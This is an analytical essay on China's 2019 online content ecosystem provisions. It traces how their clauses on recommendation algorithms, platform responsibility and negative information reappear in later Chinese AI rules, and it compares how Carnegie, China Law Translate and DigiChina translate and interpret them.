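# How Carnegie, China Law Translate and DigiChina place China's 2019 online content provisions in the history of its AI rules

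## The 2019 content provisions and the people who explained them in English

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem are a Chinese regulation on what people may post online and what internet companies must do about it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published them on 20 December 2019, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. They divide online content into what the state encourages, what it discourages and what it bans. Most of the 42 articles deal with censorship and the running of websites, but one covers algorithms that recommend content to individual users, and another mentions deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The article on recommendation is the main reason the 2019 content provisions now appear in histories of Chinese AI regulation.

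Much of the English-language work on that history comes from Matt Sheehan's policy papers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank; China Law Translate, a website founded by the legal scholar Jeremy Daum; and DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University.

### The regulator

The CAC dates from 2014. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), its central mission has always been online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity, data policy and many other internet matters. It has a place in the Communist Party's bureaucracy and a separate identity within the government. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter, explains that on the party side it is the office of a cyberspace affairs commission led by Xi Jinping. An earlier paper in Sheehan's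 series, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023), calls the CAC the clear leader in AI governance so far, but adds that its position may weaken as regulation moves beyond content control, its greatest strength.

The 2019 provisions openly include Party aims. Article 2 defines governing the online ecosystem as promoting "positive energy" (a Party phrase for uplifting content that serves official goals) and dealing with illegal and negative information. The phrase also appears in Zhuang Rongwen's first major statement as head of the CAC, an essay available in English as DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018). Zhuang signed the provisions fifteen months after that essay.

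### What the provisions require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued a draft of the provisions on 10 September 2019. Chinascope's *Beijing Asks Chinese People to Promote Communist Ideology* counted twenty categories of forbidden or disallowed content in it, and seven kinds that the authorities explicitly encouraged for the first time. The CAC's final text, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), has the same totals.

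| Class | Examples | People who produce content | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (Article 5, seven kinds) | Xi Jinping Thought, Party policy, economic achievements, content that helps the public reach consensus | The state encourages them to make it | The state encourages them to display it prominently |
| Negative (Article 7, nine kinds) | Exaggerated headlines, celebrity scandal, "improper" comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore, vulgarity | Must take measures to prevent and resist it | Must prevent and resist its spread, and keep it out of prominent positions |
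| Illegal (Article 6, eleven kinds) | Subversion, leaks of state secrets, slander of heroes and martyrs, terrorism, rumours that disturb public order, pornography | Must not make, copy or publish it | Must not transmit it |

The difference between negative and illegal information matters less for platforms than for the people who post. Under Article 10, a platform that discovers either kind must act at once, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Article 34 directs platforms to warn producers of illegal information, restrict their accounts or close them, but no article does the same for producers of negative information. Under Article 38, users who neglect their duties, which include resisting negative information, are still subject to any penalties other laws provide.

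The draft had also set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, compared the two versions in January 2020. He found little substantive change except that the fines had apparently been dropped. Articles 34 to 40 of the final text indeed contain no amounts. For most management failures, local CAC offices can summon a company for a talk, warn it and set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend updates. Companies that carry banned content can still be penalized under the Cybersecurity Law and other legislation. Under Article 39, serious offenders can also be excluded from the industry.

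Article 8 gives platforms what Chinese officials call "primary responsibility" (主体责任) for managing content, which means a company must look for bad material and deal with it without waiting for an order. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* traces the underlying duty to a 2000 regulation that required internet services to watch for illegal content and stop its distribution. Xi used the phrase "primary responsibility" at a symposium in 2016, and every relevant regulation since 2017 has included it. The chapter also warns against describing the Chinese system simply as strict liability. A platform may be strictly liable to the regulator for some banned content, but if a post infringes a private person's rights, the civil code protects a platform that acts promptly once that person complains.

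To meet this responsibility, platforms must write their own detailed rules, appoint a person in charge, train reviewers, check posts and comments, monitor their pages in real time and handle rumours. They must also run a complaints channel, keep a credit system for user accounts and prepare an annual report. Users must interact civilly and not post illegal information, and whoever runs a chat group or forum must manage what members post there. Article 20 encourages everyone to report illegal and negative content.

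### The clauses on algorithms

Three articles bear on AI. Article 11 lists the positions on a site or app that draw the most attention. Its thirteen entries include opening screens, pop-up windows, trending searches, popularity charts, the recommendation areas of shops and app stores, and the word suggestions in typing software. The state encourages platforms to improve their recommendation mechanisms and to show positive information in these positions, and forbids them to show negative information there.

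Article 12 extends this to personalised feeds. A platform that uses algorithms to push content to individual users must build a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11. It must also give staff a way to intervene manually and users a way to make their own choices. A news app could therefore no longer rank stories purely by expected clicks, because its model had to exclude illegal information and hold back negative information.

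It is less clear whether the model must also favour positive information. Sheehan summarises this as a requirement, and Article 12 does make compliance with Article 11 compulsory. But Article 11 only "encourages" (鼓励) favouring positive content, and the penalty in Article 36 for breaching Article 11 covers only the ban on negative content. Sheehan's reading is firmer than the wording but defensible, since Article 37 separately penalises breaches of Article 12, and a cautious company would probably have promoted the approved content anyway. Sheehan also connects manual intervention with lists of hot topics and top searches, whereas the 2019 text connects it with personalised feeds. Only the 2022 algorithmic recommendation provisions explicitly link it to those lists.

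Article 23 forbids platforms, producers and users from using "deep learning, virtual reality" and other new technologies for activities that laws or administrative regulations already prohibit. It creates no new offence and imposes no labelling or testing duty. It does very little to regulate AI, though it shows that the drafters had the technology in mind.

### The first readings in English

Few early reports in English treated the provisions as a rule about AI. An exception was the Benton Institute's *China's New Internet-Censorship Rules Highlight Role of Algorithms* (2019), a news summary of a few sentences published two days after the provisions. Hunton's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes into Effect* (2020), a law firm's summary for companies, mentions the deep learning clause but omits Article 12, which covers recommendation models.

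Article 2 names government, companies, society and internet users as participants in governance. Bandurski connected this with Xi's revival of the "mass line", the Maoist practice of enlisting ordinary people in the Party's work. He noted that earlier leaders had also called for positive propaganda, but as a duty of the news media, and they seldom spelled out its content. The 2019 provisions listed seven items and addressed them to anyone who produces content online. The text supports his point about broad participation, though most of the detailed duties fall on platforms.

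*China's good netizens*, which Lenz wrote at MERICS, a German research institute on China, described a state that had long removed unwelcome content and was now turning to regulation to promote content it liked. He mentioned recommendation, giving the list of trending topics on Weibo, a microblogging platform, as an example of where platforms should make approved content visible. He thought the vague definitions helped the authorities, because people who do not know what is allowed will censor themselves.

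Other reports described the provisions as less new. The Star's *China's new Internet censorship rules outline direction for content* (2020) said they combined separate rules on live-streaming, news and chat groups into one system and made platforms more liable. Goldkorn, in *China adopts new rules for tighter internet censorship*, likewise thought the provisions mainly simplified powers the state already had. This description fits the list of illegal information better than it fits the list of encouraged content or Article 12.

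### Daum, DigiChina and Sheehan

Several of these writers relied on China Law Translate's English text or sent their readers to it. The site's founder, Jeremy Daum, is a senior fellow at the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School and worked in China for many years, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025). He started the site in 2013, when a wave of long new laws had colleagues translating the same documents without sharing the results. In an interview with China Law & Policy, *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015), he explained that the site then split each document into single sentences, let any visitor change the English, and kept a record of every change. Asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum said that he didn't, but that every reader could correct a mistake. The site also carries his own commentary, in which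 he called some of the new conditions in the 2019 provisions "distressingly vague and easily abused".

DigiChina works more like a small journal, with named translators and an editor. For DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Rogier Creemers revised a translation of the earlier draft, and Graham Webster added a summary of the changes. DigiChina also runs a forum where invited specialists comment on new rules.

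Sheehan, a fellow at Carnegie who specialises in Chinese AI, writes long analytical papers. He uses a method he calls reverse engineering, breaking a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements and tracing each to its source.

The three are not independent of one another. Webster edited DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation of the draft rules on chatbots and similar services, and drew on China Law Translate's version, according to the introductory note. Sheehan's 2024 paper links to China Law Translate for the 2019 provisions and Daum's commentary on them, and to both China Law Translate and DigiChina for the 2022 rules on algorithms. Sheehan also thanks Daum and two others for "feedback and corrections" on an early draft. This mutual checking probably catches errors, but it also makes agreement among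 the three about a phrase weaker evidence than three separate readings would be.

### Ecosystem or ecology, negative or harmful

The provisions have no official English title in general use, and translators have rendered both the title and 不良, the word for discouraged content, in different ways. *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (Hao, 2024) is one full translation.

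| Source | Title in English | Word for 不良 information |
|---|---|---|
| China Law Translate | Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem | Negative |
| Lenz | Provisions on Governance of the Online Content Ecosystem | Undesired |
| *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* | Regulation on Governance of Online Information Ecology | Harmful |
| Hunton | Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology | To be prevented |
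| Hao | Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents | Adverse, harmful or unhealthy |

The Chinese word 生态 can mean "ecology" or "ecosystem". "Ecosystem" is the English business term for a set of companies and users that depend on each other, and it suits a regulation with separate chapters for producers, platforms, users and industry bodies. "Ecological governance" sounds like pollution control, which is misleading about the subject but closer to the official talk of a clean cyberspace. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, a Georgetown University translation of a report on a November 2025 Politburo meeting where the term was still in use, also chooses "ecosystem".

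The translation of "negative" matters more. In English, negative content suggests criticism and bad news, and some readers took it that way. The headline of Business Insider's *China introduced a sweeping new law that bans people from posting all negative content* (2020) presented a duty to "prevent and resist" as a ban, and a lawyer writing on the Harris Sliwoski law blog concluded that news sites could carry no bad news on their front pages. But much of Article 7 is about clickbait, gossip and gore. Translation doesn't fully explain the reaction, because Chinese internet users, who could read the original, also complained that there would now be only good news. The item on improper comment about disasters gave them grounds for this in the first months of the coronavirus outbreak. Goldkorn cited a Radio Free Asia report that platforms were closing large numbers of accounts the day after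 the provisions took effect.

"Harmful" makes the Chinese category look more familiar than it is, because Western debates use the term for content that does damage without being illegal. The Chinese list includes vulgarity and exaggerated headlines, which don't have to hurt anyone.

These translation choices matter to anyone checking whether later rules repeat the 2019 wording. Hao's translation alone uses three English words for 不良, so a reader could mistake one Chinese category for three. In its version of Article 8, a platform must "perform its duties as the information content administrator", which an English reader would not recognise as "primary responsibility".

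## Which 2019 clauses reappear in later AI rules

Chinese regulators reuse a lot of standard phrasing, so two rules can look alike even if neither was based on the other. For example, Article 7 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions, which have governed recommendation systems since March 2022, uses the phrase "primary responsibility" for "algorithmic security". The Cyberspace Administration of China used the phrase again, for information security, in Article 7 of the deep synthesis provisions, the November 2022 rules on media that AI generates or alters. But Chinese internet rules were already using the phrase in 2017, so its reappearance is not evidence that the later rules drew on the 2019 content provisions.

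Copied wording is stronger evidence that a later rule drew on the 2019 provisions when the phrase is unusual. A cross-reference, where the drafters of the later rule tell companies to follow the earlier one, is stronger still. A similar aim is weak evidence, because the CAC was trying to keep unwelcome content off the internet well before 2019.

### Front pages and hot searches

Article 11 of the 2022 algorithmic recommendation provisions copies the 2019 content provisions most clearly, condensing their Articles 11 and 12 into one sentence. Article 6 of the 2022 provisions reuses a few more of the 2019 words. The table sets the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2019 wording beside the Chinese text that DigiChina prints under its translation of the 2022 provisions.

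| Element | 2019 content provisions | Algorithmic recommendation provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold mainstream values | 坚持主流价值导向 (Art. 11) | 坚持主流价值导向 (Art. 6) |
| Improve recommendation | 优化信息推荐机制 (Art. 11) | 优化算法推荐服务机制 (Art. 6) |
| Manage the "ecology" of pages | 加强版面页面生态管理 (Art. 11) | 加强算法推荐服务版面页面生态管理 (Art. 11) |
| Manual intervention and user choice | 建立健全人工干预和用户自主选择机制 (Art. 12) | 建立完善人工干预和用户自主选择机制 (Art. 11) |
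| Prominent positions | Thirteen entries, among them 首页首屏, 热搜, 精选, 榜单类 and 弹窗 (Art. 11) | 首页首屏、热搜、精选、榜单类、弹窗 (Art. 11) |
| Show approved content | 积极呈现本规定第五条规定的信息 (Art. 11) | 积极呈现符合主流价值导向的信息 (Art. 11) |

All five positions named in the 2022 text are also in the 2019 list: front pages, hot searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. Both texts also use the phrase "page ecology management", which is odd in Chinese as well as in English, so the repetition is unlikely to be an accident. Zhuang Rongwen signed both documents for the CAC, the second with the heads of three other agencies.

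The 2022 article also makes two important changes to the 2019 wording. It replaces "encouraged" (鼓励) with "shall" (应当), so providers must now show approved content in prominent positions. For algorithmic services, this settles the doubt about whether the 2019 text required promotion of positive information or only invited it. But what they must promote is less clear. The 2019 article pointed to the seven kinds of positive information in Article 5, while the 2022 article refers only to information that fits mainstream values, which it doesn't define, so a careful company would probably still consult the older list.

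The 2022 rules extend manual intervention beyond personalised feeds, because Article 2 defines algorithmic recommendation to include ranking, search filtering and content generation. The 2019 provisions only mention user choice, but Article 17 of the 2022 rules requires services to offer either an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and to let users delete the tags attached to them.

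The 2019 sentence banning negative information in prominent positions has no counterpart in the new Article 11, but it remained in force with the rest of the 2019 provisions. Article 6 of the 2022 rules also requires providers to "prevent and resist" (防范和抵制, the same verbs the 2019 provisions use) the spread of such information.

The 2022 rules made promoting approved content compulsory but set no specific fine for failing to do so. Article 31 introduces fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of many articles, but not Articles 6 and 11. Article 32 refers breaches of those two to other applicable laws, regulations and departmental rules. The 2019 provisions are a departmental rule, meaning one issued by a ministry-level body, and they set out their own sequence of talks, warnings and suspended updates.

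### The reference back in Article 9

Article 9 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions has a direct legal link to the 2019 content provisions, but it is easy to miss in English. In DigiChina's translation, a provider that finds "harmful information" must deal with it under "online information content ecology management-related regulations". "Harmful" translates 不良, the class that this history calls negative. The Chinese for the regulations, 网络信息内容生态治理有关规定, is the title of the 2019 provisions with 有关 ("relevant") inserted.

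The drafters put title marks (《》) around the laws named in Article 1 but not around this reference. It is therefore generic and would also cover any later rule on the same subject. The 2019 provisions are still the obvious ones for a company to consult, because they list what counts as negative information.

The algorithmic recommendation provisions mention negative information in Articles 6, 9 and 10 but never define it, so they depend on the list in the 2019 provisions. Suppose a video app finds a clip whose title wildly exaggerates its content. Article 9 of the recommendation provisions requires the company to handle the clip under the 2019 content ecosystem rules. Article 7 of those rules lists exaggerated titles first among nine kinds of negative information, Article 10 requires the company to act at once, keep a record and report the clip, and Article 11 keeps it off the front page.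 For illegal information, Article 9 of the recommendation provisions itself requires the company to stop transmission, delete the material, prevent its spread, keep records and report.

The 2022 drafters also added new duties based on the 2019 categories of illegal and negative information. Article 9 requires providers to maintain databases of features for recognising such information. Article 10 forbids them to record keywords from it as a user's interests and recommend content on that basis. For example, a platform may not tag a user who reads about celebrity scandals with "scandal" and use the tag to recommend more. The 2019 text does not regulate the workings of recommendation systems in this much detail.

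### Fake accounts, traffic and minors

Article 24 of the 2019 content provisions bans faking traffic, hijacking traffic, registering false accounts, trading accounts illegally and manipulating users' accounts. (Hao translates the first as "tamper with" traffic, but the Chinese, 流量造假, means faking it.) Article 14 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions repeats the three items about accounts in the same words and order (虚假注册账号、非法交易账号、操纵用户账号). It replaces the two items about traffic with a ban on fake likes, comments and reshares, which is more specific and partly overlaps with them.

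Article 14 also reuses a phrase from Article 22 of the 2019 text, "interfering with the presentation of information" (干预信息呈现), for a different purpose. The 2019 article prohibited interfering to harm someone's rights or make an illegal profit. The 2022 article concerns influencing online opinion and evading supervision, and its examples include manipulating ranked lists and controlling hot searches. Article 11 of the same rules requires providers to put approved content in those lists. The rules evidently prohibit companies from steering opinion for their own ends or a client's, but not all steering of opinion.

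The 2019 article covered users, producers and platforms, but Article 14 covers only providers of algorithmic services. The sanctions also grew, since a breach of the 2019 article led only to penalties under other laws, while Article 14 is one of the articles that carry the new fines.

The clause on children follows the 2019 text even more closely. One of the nine kinds of negative information in 2019 was content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe or antisocial behaviour or pick up bad habits. Article 18 of the 2022 rules repeats that description almost character for character but, as with the front pages, makes the duty stricter. Providers must not push such content to minors, and they must develop modes suitable for minors, which Article 13 of the 2019 text only encouraged.

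### The ban on synthetic fake news

At least one clause in the later rules appears to come from a 2019 document other than the content provisions. Article 13 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions forbids providers to generate or synthesise fake news, a ban that was absent from the August 2021 draft. In the summary of changes above DigiChina's translation, Graham Webster notes that it parallels Article 11 of the 2019 audiovisual provisions, and thanks Jeremy Daum for the reference. The CAC and other agencies had issued those rules on online audio and video a month before the content provisions.

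Daum identified the parallel. It doesn't prove which texts the drafters used, but it makes the audiovisual provisions, also from 2019, the likelier main source for the later rules on deepfakes. The content provisions don't ban synthetic news, and their Article 23 only forbids using deep learning for things that are already illegal. The Cyberspace Administration of China repeated the audiovisual provisions' ban in Article 6 of the deep synthesis provisions, which forbids both providers and users from making or spreading fake news with the technology.

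### Creemers on what was new

In August 2021, the specialists who worked most closely with China's draft rules on recommendation algorithms did not see the 2019 material in them. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) published their translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, on the day the draft came out. DigiChina's forum of first reactions, *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*, has the same date. In it, Toner (2021) wrote that China was "breaking new regulatory ground" by regulating recommendation systems specifically.

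Rogier Creemers, a lecturer at Leiden University, wrote in the same forum that the draft was the CAC's first comprehensive effort to deal with how platforms present and prioritise content. Observers already knew about censorship and propaganda, but this aspect of control, he wrote, had "thus far, not been addressed explicitly".

"Comprehensive" is right, because only two of the 2019 provisions' 42 articles dealt with the subject, and none covered user tags or explaining how a ranking works. But "not explicitly" is too strong, because those two articles, 11 and 12, were about which content platforms should put first. This was noticed at the time. The South China Morning Post headlined its report on the 2019 draft *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*, which would almost fit the 2021 draft too.

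Paul Triolo, the forum's third contributor, quoted the phrases about mainstream values, home pages and pop-up windows from draft Articles 6 and 11. He attributed them to the backlash against large platforms and Xi's demand that technology companies benefit society. The wording was already two years old, so those pressures can't explain it, though they may well explain the draft's timing.

By April 2023, when the CAC published draft measures on generative AI, Creemers was stressing continuity. Webster and Toner opened a second DigiChina forum, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, where Toner treated the deep synthesis provisions as the main point of reference for the new draft. Creemers looked further back and found the draft "unsurprising", because the CAC had produced very similar rules for all kinds of online content since gaining authority over it in 2014. He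 thought the lists of prohibited content, the liability of major service providers and the security requirements all echoed earlier regulation.

The two comments are compatible because the first was about the ordering of content and the second was about bans, liability and security. Neither treats the 2019 provisions as special. The later comment would make them one item in a series that began five years earlier. That seems fair for the clauses on prohibited content, but less so for those on recommendation.

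### Daum on old law and new technology

Daum made a similar argument that month on the Sinica podcast, in *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. When Kuo asked about the reasons for the draft, Daum said that in all of these regulations the authorities are dealing with "essentially the same problems just as new tech applies to them". He agreed with Bill Clinton that controlling the internet is like nailing Jell-O to a wall, though many people think China proved Clinton wrong. In Daum's view, the Jell-O keeps slipping and the government keeps adding nails. He mentioned separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, instant messaging, algorithms and e-commerce.

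Daum thought the draft was partly meant for censorship, but he preferred to see it as an attempt to apply China's existing laws, including its whole "data regime", to the new technology. He grouped the draft's concerns into content control, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and the protection of personal data, and noted that most were familiar outside China too. Speech was a special case because the state had regulated it long before the internet. As an earlier example of old law being extended online, he cited the authorities' use in 2013 of the street offence of "picking quarrels" against online rumours. He also called the draft a "band aid" to distinguish it from long-term plans such as creating a data market.

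This supports continuity of purpose over a long period, but Daum did not mention the 2019 content provisions. Kuo called the deep synthesis provisions the draft's "direct ancestor" and attributed that view to a written overview by Daum. Daum himself said the two sets of rules defined technologies that differed little. Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, started her history of AI regulation with the rules on recommendation algorithms.

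Daum's observation that the draft made the people who create the tools liable "as the content producers" leads back to the 2019 provisions. Article 9 of the interim generative AI measures, which the CAC issued in July 2023, gives providers the responsibility of a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). Article 41 of the 2019 provisions defines the same term as an organisation or person that makes, copies or publishes online content. Under that definition, a chatbot company is subject to the rules for people who post as well as the rules for platforms. It may not make illegal information and must take measures against making negative information. The generative AI measures do not cite the 2019 provisions for the term, but they almost certainly took it from there.

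### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The labelling measures of March 2025 require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. In Article 1, the Cyberspace Administration of China names the Cybersecurity Law, the algorithmic recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures as their legal bases, but not the 2019 content provisions.

Omitting the 2019 provisions does not always mean much. Article 1 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions and Article 1 of the deep synthesis provisions name only laws and administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules like the 2019 provisions. But the labelling measures do list departmental rules, and they still leave out the 2019 provisions. The CAC has cited the 2019 provisions elsewhere. The rules on online comments that took effect in December 2022 name them as a legal basis, according to Launch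 in China's translation, *China Measures for the Administration of Internet Posting and Commenting Services*.

The difference makes sense because the 2019 provisions contain no labelling duty. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the labelling measures as implementing the requirements in the three AI rules. A CAC official, in a statement carried by zgm.cn (2025), likewise said that they fill in the details of earlier departmental rules. The official also complained that synthetic content was damaging the "online ecosystem" (网络生态), but this shows only that the measures share an aim and vocabulary with the 2019 provisions.

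Mok (2025), in *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, defines those who must check the labels as service providers offering "online information content propagation services". This is very close to the definition of a platform in Article 41 of the 2019 provisions. The new duty to check labels falls on companies that the CAC had already made responsible for monitoring content.

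The latest of these rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. The CAC did not list the 2019 content provisions among the legal bases in the December 2025 draft, and the final version does not mention them. Article 26 of the final version does refer to the algorithmic recommendation provisions for filing algorithms.

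Article 8 forbids these services to generate content for minors that, in the summary by China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026), could "encourage unsafe behavior, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits". The 2019 list of negative information already included unsafe behaviour and bad habits, but not extreme emotional responses. The shared wording may not have come directly from the 2019 provisions, since the algorithmic recommendation provisions later repeated it and the 2026 rules cite a separate regulation on protecting minors online.

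The article on complaints also shows, more clearly, a 2019 clause reaching a later text through an intermediate version. The 2019 article required platforms to provide a convenient channel for complaints, handle them promptly and report the result. The 2022 drafters added user appeals, a clear procedure and time limits for replies. Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2026 text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, includes all these additions, so its drafters probably worked from the 2022 version or a later one.

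The 2026 rules' clauses on emotional attachment have no counterpart in the 2019 provisions. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, and refuse to supply minors with virtual relatives or partners.

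## Sheehan's account of why the 2019 rules were written and replaced

The matching clauses show that the CAC reused its 2019 wording, but not why it wrote the rules in 2019 or why it returned to the same subjects in 2021. Sheehan tries to explain both in his two Carnegie papers.

### Reverse engineering and the policy funnel

Sheehan introduced his reverse-engineering method in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He sorts his findings into a four-layer "policy funnel". The examples below come from the diagrams in the 2024 paper.

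| Layer | What belongs in it | Example from the rules on recommendation algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world roots | Economic, social and technological changes that create a need for policy | The news app Toutiao becomes popular, 2014–2017 |
| Xi Jinping and Party ideology | The beliefs through which officials understand the change | The Party objects to algorithms deciding what people read, 2016–2018 |
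| "World of ideas" | Debate among academics, think tanks, journalists and companies | Academics and think tanks call for regulation and work on standards, 2018–2020 |
| Party and government bureaucracy | The bodies that draft and approve rules | The CAC issues two partial rules in late 2019, and the Party asks for more in December 2020 |

Sheehan writes that ideas often "pinball" back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in a fixed order. The connecting lines in the fullest diagram do not necessarily represent causes, according to the note under it. The funnel is therefore a way of arranging events, and each link between them needs its own evidence.

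The 2023 paper's table of notable Chinese documents on AI governance includes neither of the 2019 rules. Sheehan limited the paper to national documents that "explicitly and primarily target AI or algorithms". The 2019 content provisions do not meet that criterion, because Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's text names online information content as the main object of governance. But the table includes the Party's December 2020 outline on building a "rule of law society", a general plan that mentions recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in part of one sentence. Sheehan lists it as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on both.

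The 2023 paper credits the CAC with getting its "pet issues" in front of the Party's Central Committee, which then approved them for regulation. It omits the two rules the CAC had already written on these issues in late 2019. The 2024 paper adds them, and in it Sheehan calls them the CAC's "first stab" at formally regulating these technologies. The CAC wrote them a year before the Party leadership asked for rules on either subject.

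### Toutiao and the missing editor

Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") is a news app that fills each user's feed by algorithm. ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched it in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao only matched people with things that interested them. He did not want it to teach anyone values and rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied, without naming the app, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

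In September 2017 the newspaper attacked recommendation algorithms on its website on three consecutive days. In one article it blamed the spread of vulgar content on the replacement of human editors, and in another it complained that readers were trapped in an "information cocoon". In the last, which dealt with copyright, it called on the government to improve its rules.

Regulators penalised ByteDance within months. The CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and two days later the company replaced the app's default channel of social news with one named after Xi's slogan "new era". In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values.

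Sheehan accepts that some complaints about such apps were justified. Toutiao had carried dubious medical advertisements, and an employee of another app told him that its team put more sexual content in people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. But he thinks the main cause was political. Since 1949 the Party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let an algorithm choose which stories to feature.

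This explanation fits the 2019 content provisions better than Sheehan points out. Article 12 requires platforms to give staff a way to intervene in personalised feeds, which restores a person whom the authorities can blame. Article 11 lists the display positions that an editor would once have filled.

Sheehan's searches of state media are weaker evidence. He uses the frequency of a term as a rough proxy for the Party's interest, and reads the 2017 articles as advance notice of policy. He also says that state media sometimes explain a decision after the authorities have taken it, and a word count can't distinguish the two. Here the penalties came after the articles, which supports his reading. His search results also changed between papers. In the 2023 paper he dates the term "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) to the backlash of 2017, but in the 2024 paper he finds it in occasional business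 and technology articles from 2014 to 2016. He treats the term as the first clue to the later regulation's origins because it is in that regulation's title, but it was already in Article 12 of the 2019 content provisions.

### The technical committee and Zao

In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and government bodies, to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee on AI's role in online content. The committee, led by a think tank under the industry ministry, worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the use of AI to detect illegal content.

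The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance was offering companies a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation.

The pledge and the 2019 content provisions both combine approved content with user choice, so ideas probably passed between the two. But Sheehan's source, a 2020 slide deck recapping the committee's first year, is good evidence of what the members worked on but no evidence that the CAC's drafters used their work. Sheehan says only that the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out ideas for regulating them.

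The committee's work on deepfakes came too late to have had much influence on the 2019 rules. It began collecting examples of deepfake software from companies in January 2020, but the audiovisual provisions date from 18 November 2019 and took effect on 1 January 2020 (Mok 2020, *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services*).

Public anger over face-swapping grew quickly in 2019. In February, a user called "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the draft civil code against using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The face-swapping app Zao came out in August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy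 director about regulating it, and the audiovisual provisions came out less than three months after the app's release.

Sheehan calls those provisions "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. The timing supports him, but the provisions cover much more than deepfakes. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) mentions identity checks on users, complaint channels and a credit system. The three agencies that issued the provisions may already have been preparing general rules for video services and added the clauses on deepfakes after Zao.

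Sheehan also quotes an analysis on the CAC's website that praised the regulator for meeting the public's "urgent demands". The page he links to is from December 2022, a few weeks after the CAC had finished the deep synthesis provisions, so it is little evidence of what officials were thinking in 2019.

There is no such trigger for the 2019 content provisions. Sheehan asks why both rules came out when they did, but for the content provisions he explains only why they fell short. The CAC published the draft in September 2019, about seventeen months after it blocked downloads of Toutiao. The Toutiao affair explains why the CAC cared about recommendation, but not why it published the draft when it did.

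### A "relatively crude preview"

Sheehan considers the two rules "a relatively crude preview" of many requirements in the more robust regulations of 2021 and 2022. He criticises the audiovisual provisions because their scope and labelling duties were vague. He faults the content provisions because recommendation algorithms were not their main subject, and because they required platforms to respect users' choices without defining what users could choose.

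Sheehan is right about the main subject of the 2019 rules, since only two of the 42 articles deal with recommendation. He is also right that they left a gap on user choice, because a platform could have met Article 12 by offering a menu of favourite topics. The August 2021 draft, translated by Toner and colleagues, is much more exact. Its Article 15 already contains the choices about personalisation and user tags found in the final rules. It also entitles users to an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests.

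Sheehan's conclusion that getting this clarity "would require" a regulation wholly about recommendation algorithms doesn't follow, because Article 15 of the draft has three short paragraphs that the CAC could have put into the 2019 text or added later by amendment. The CAC must have had other reasons too for writing a separate regulation, and Sheehan gives one elsewhere in the paper. He writes that the CAC left much to companies' self-regulation from 2015 to 2019, then became more hands-on and sometimes uncompromising from 2020 to 2022. A brief clause on user choice suited the earlier approach but would have looked weak in 2021, even if perfectly drafted.

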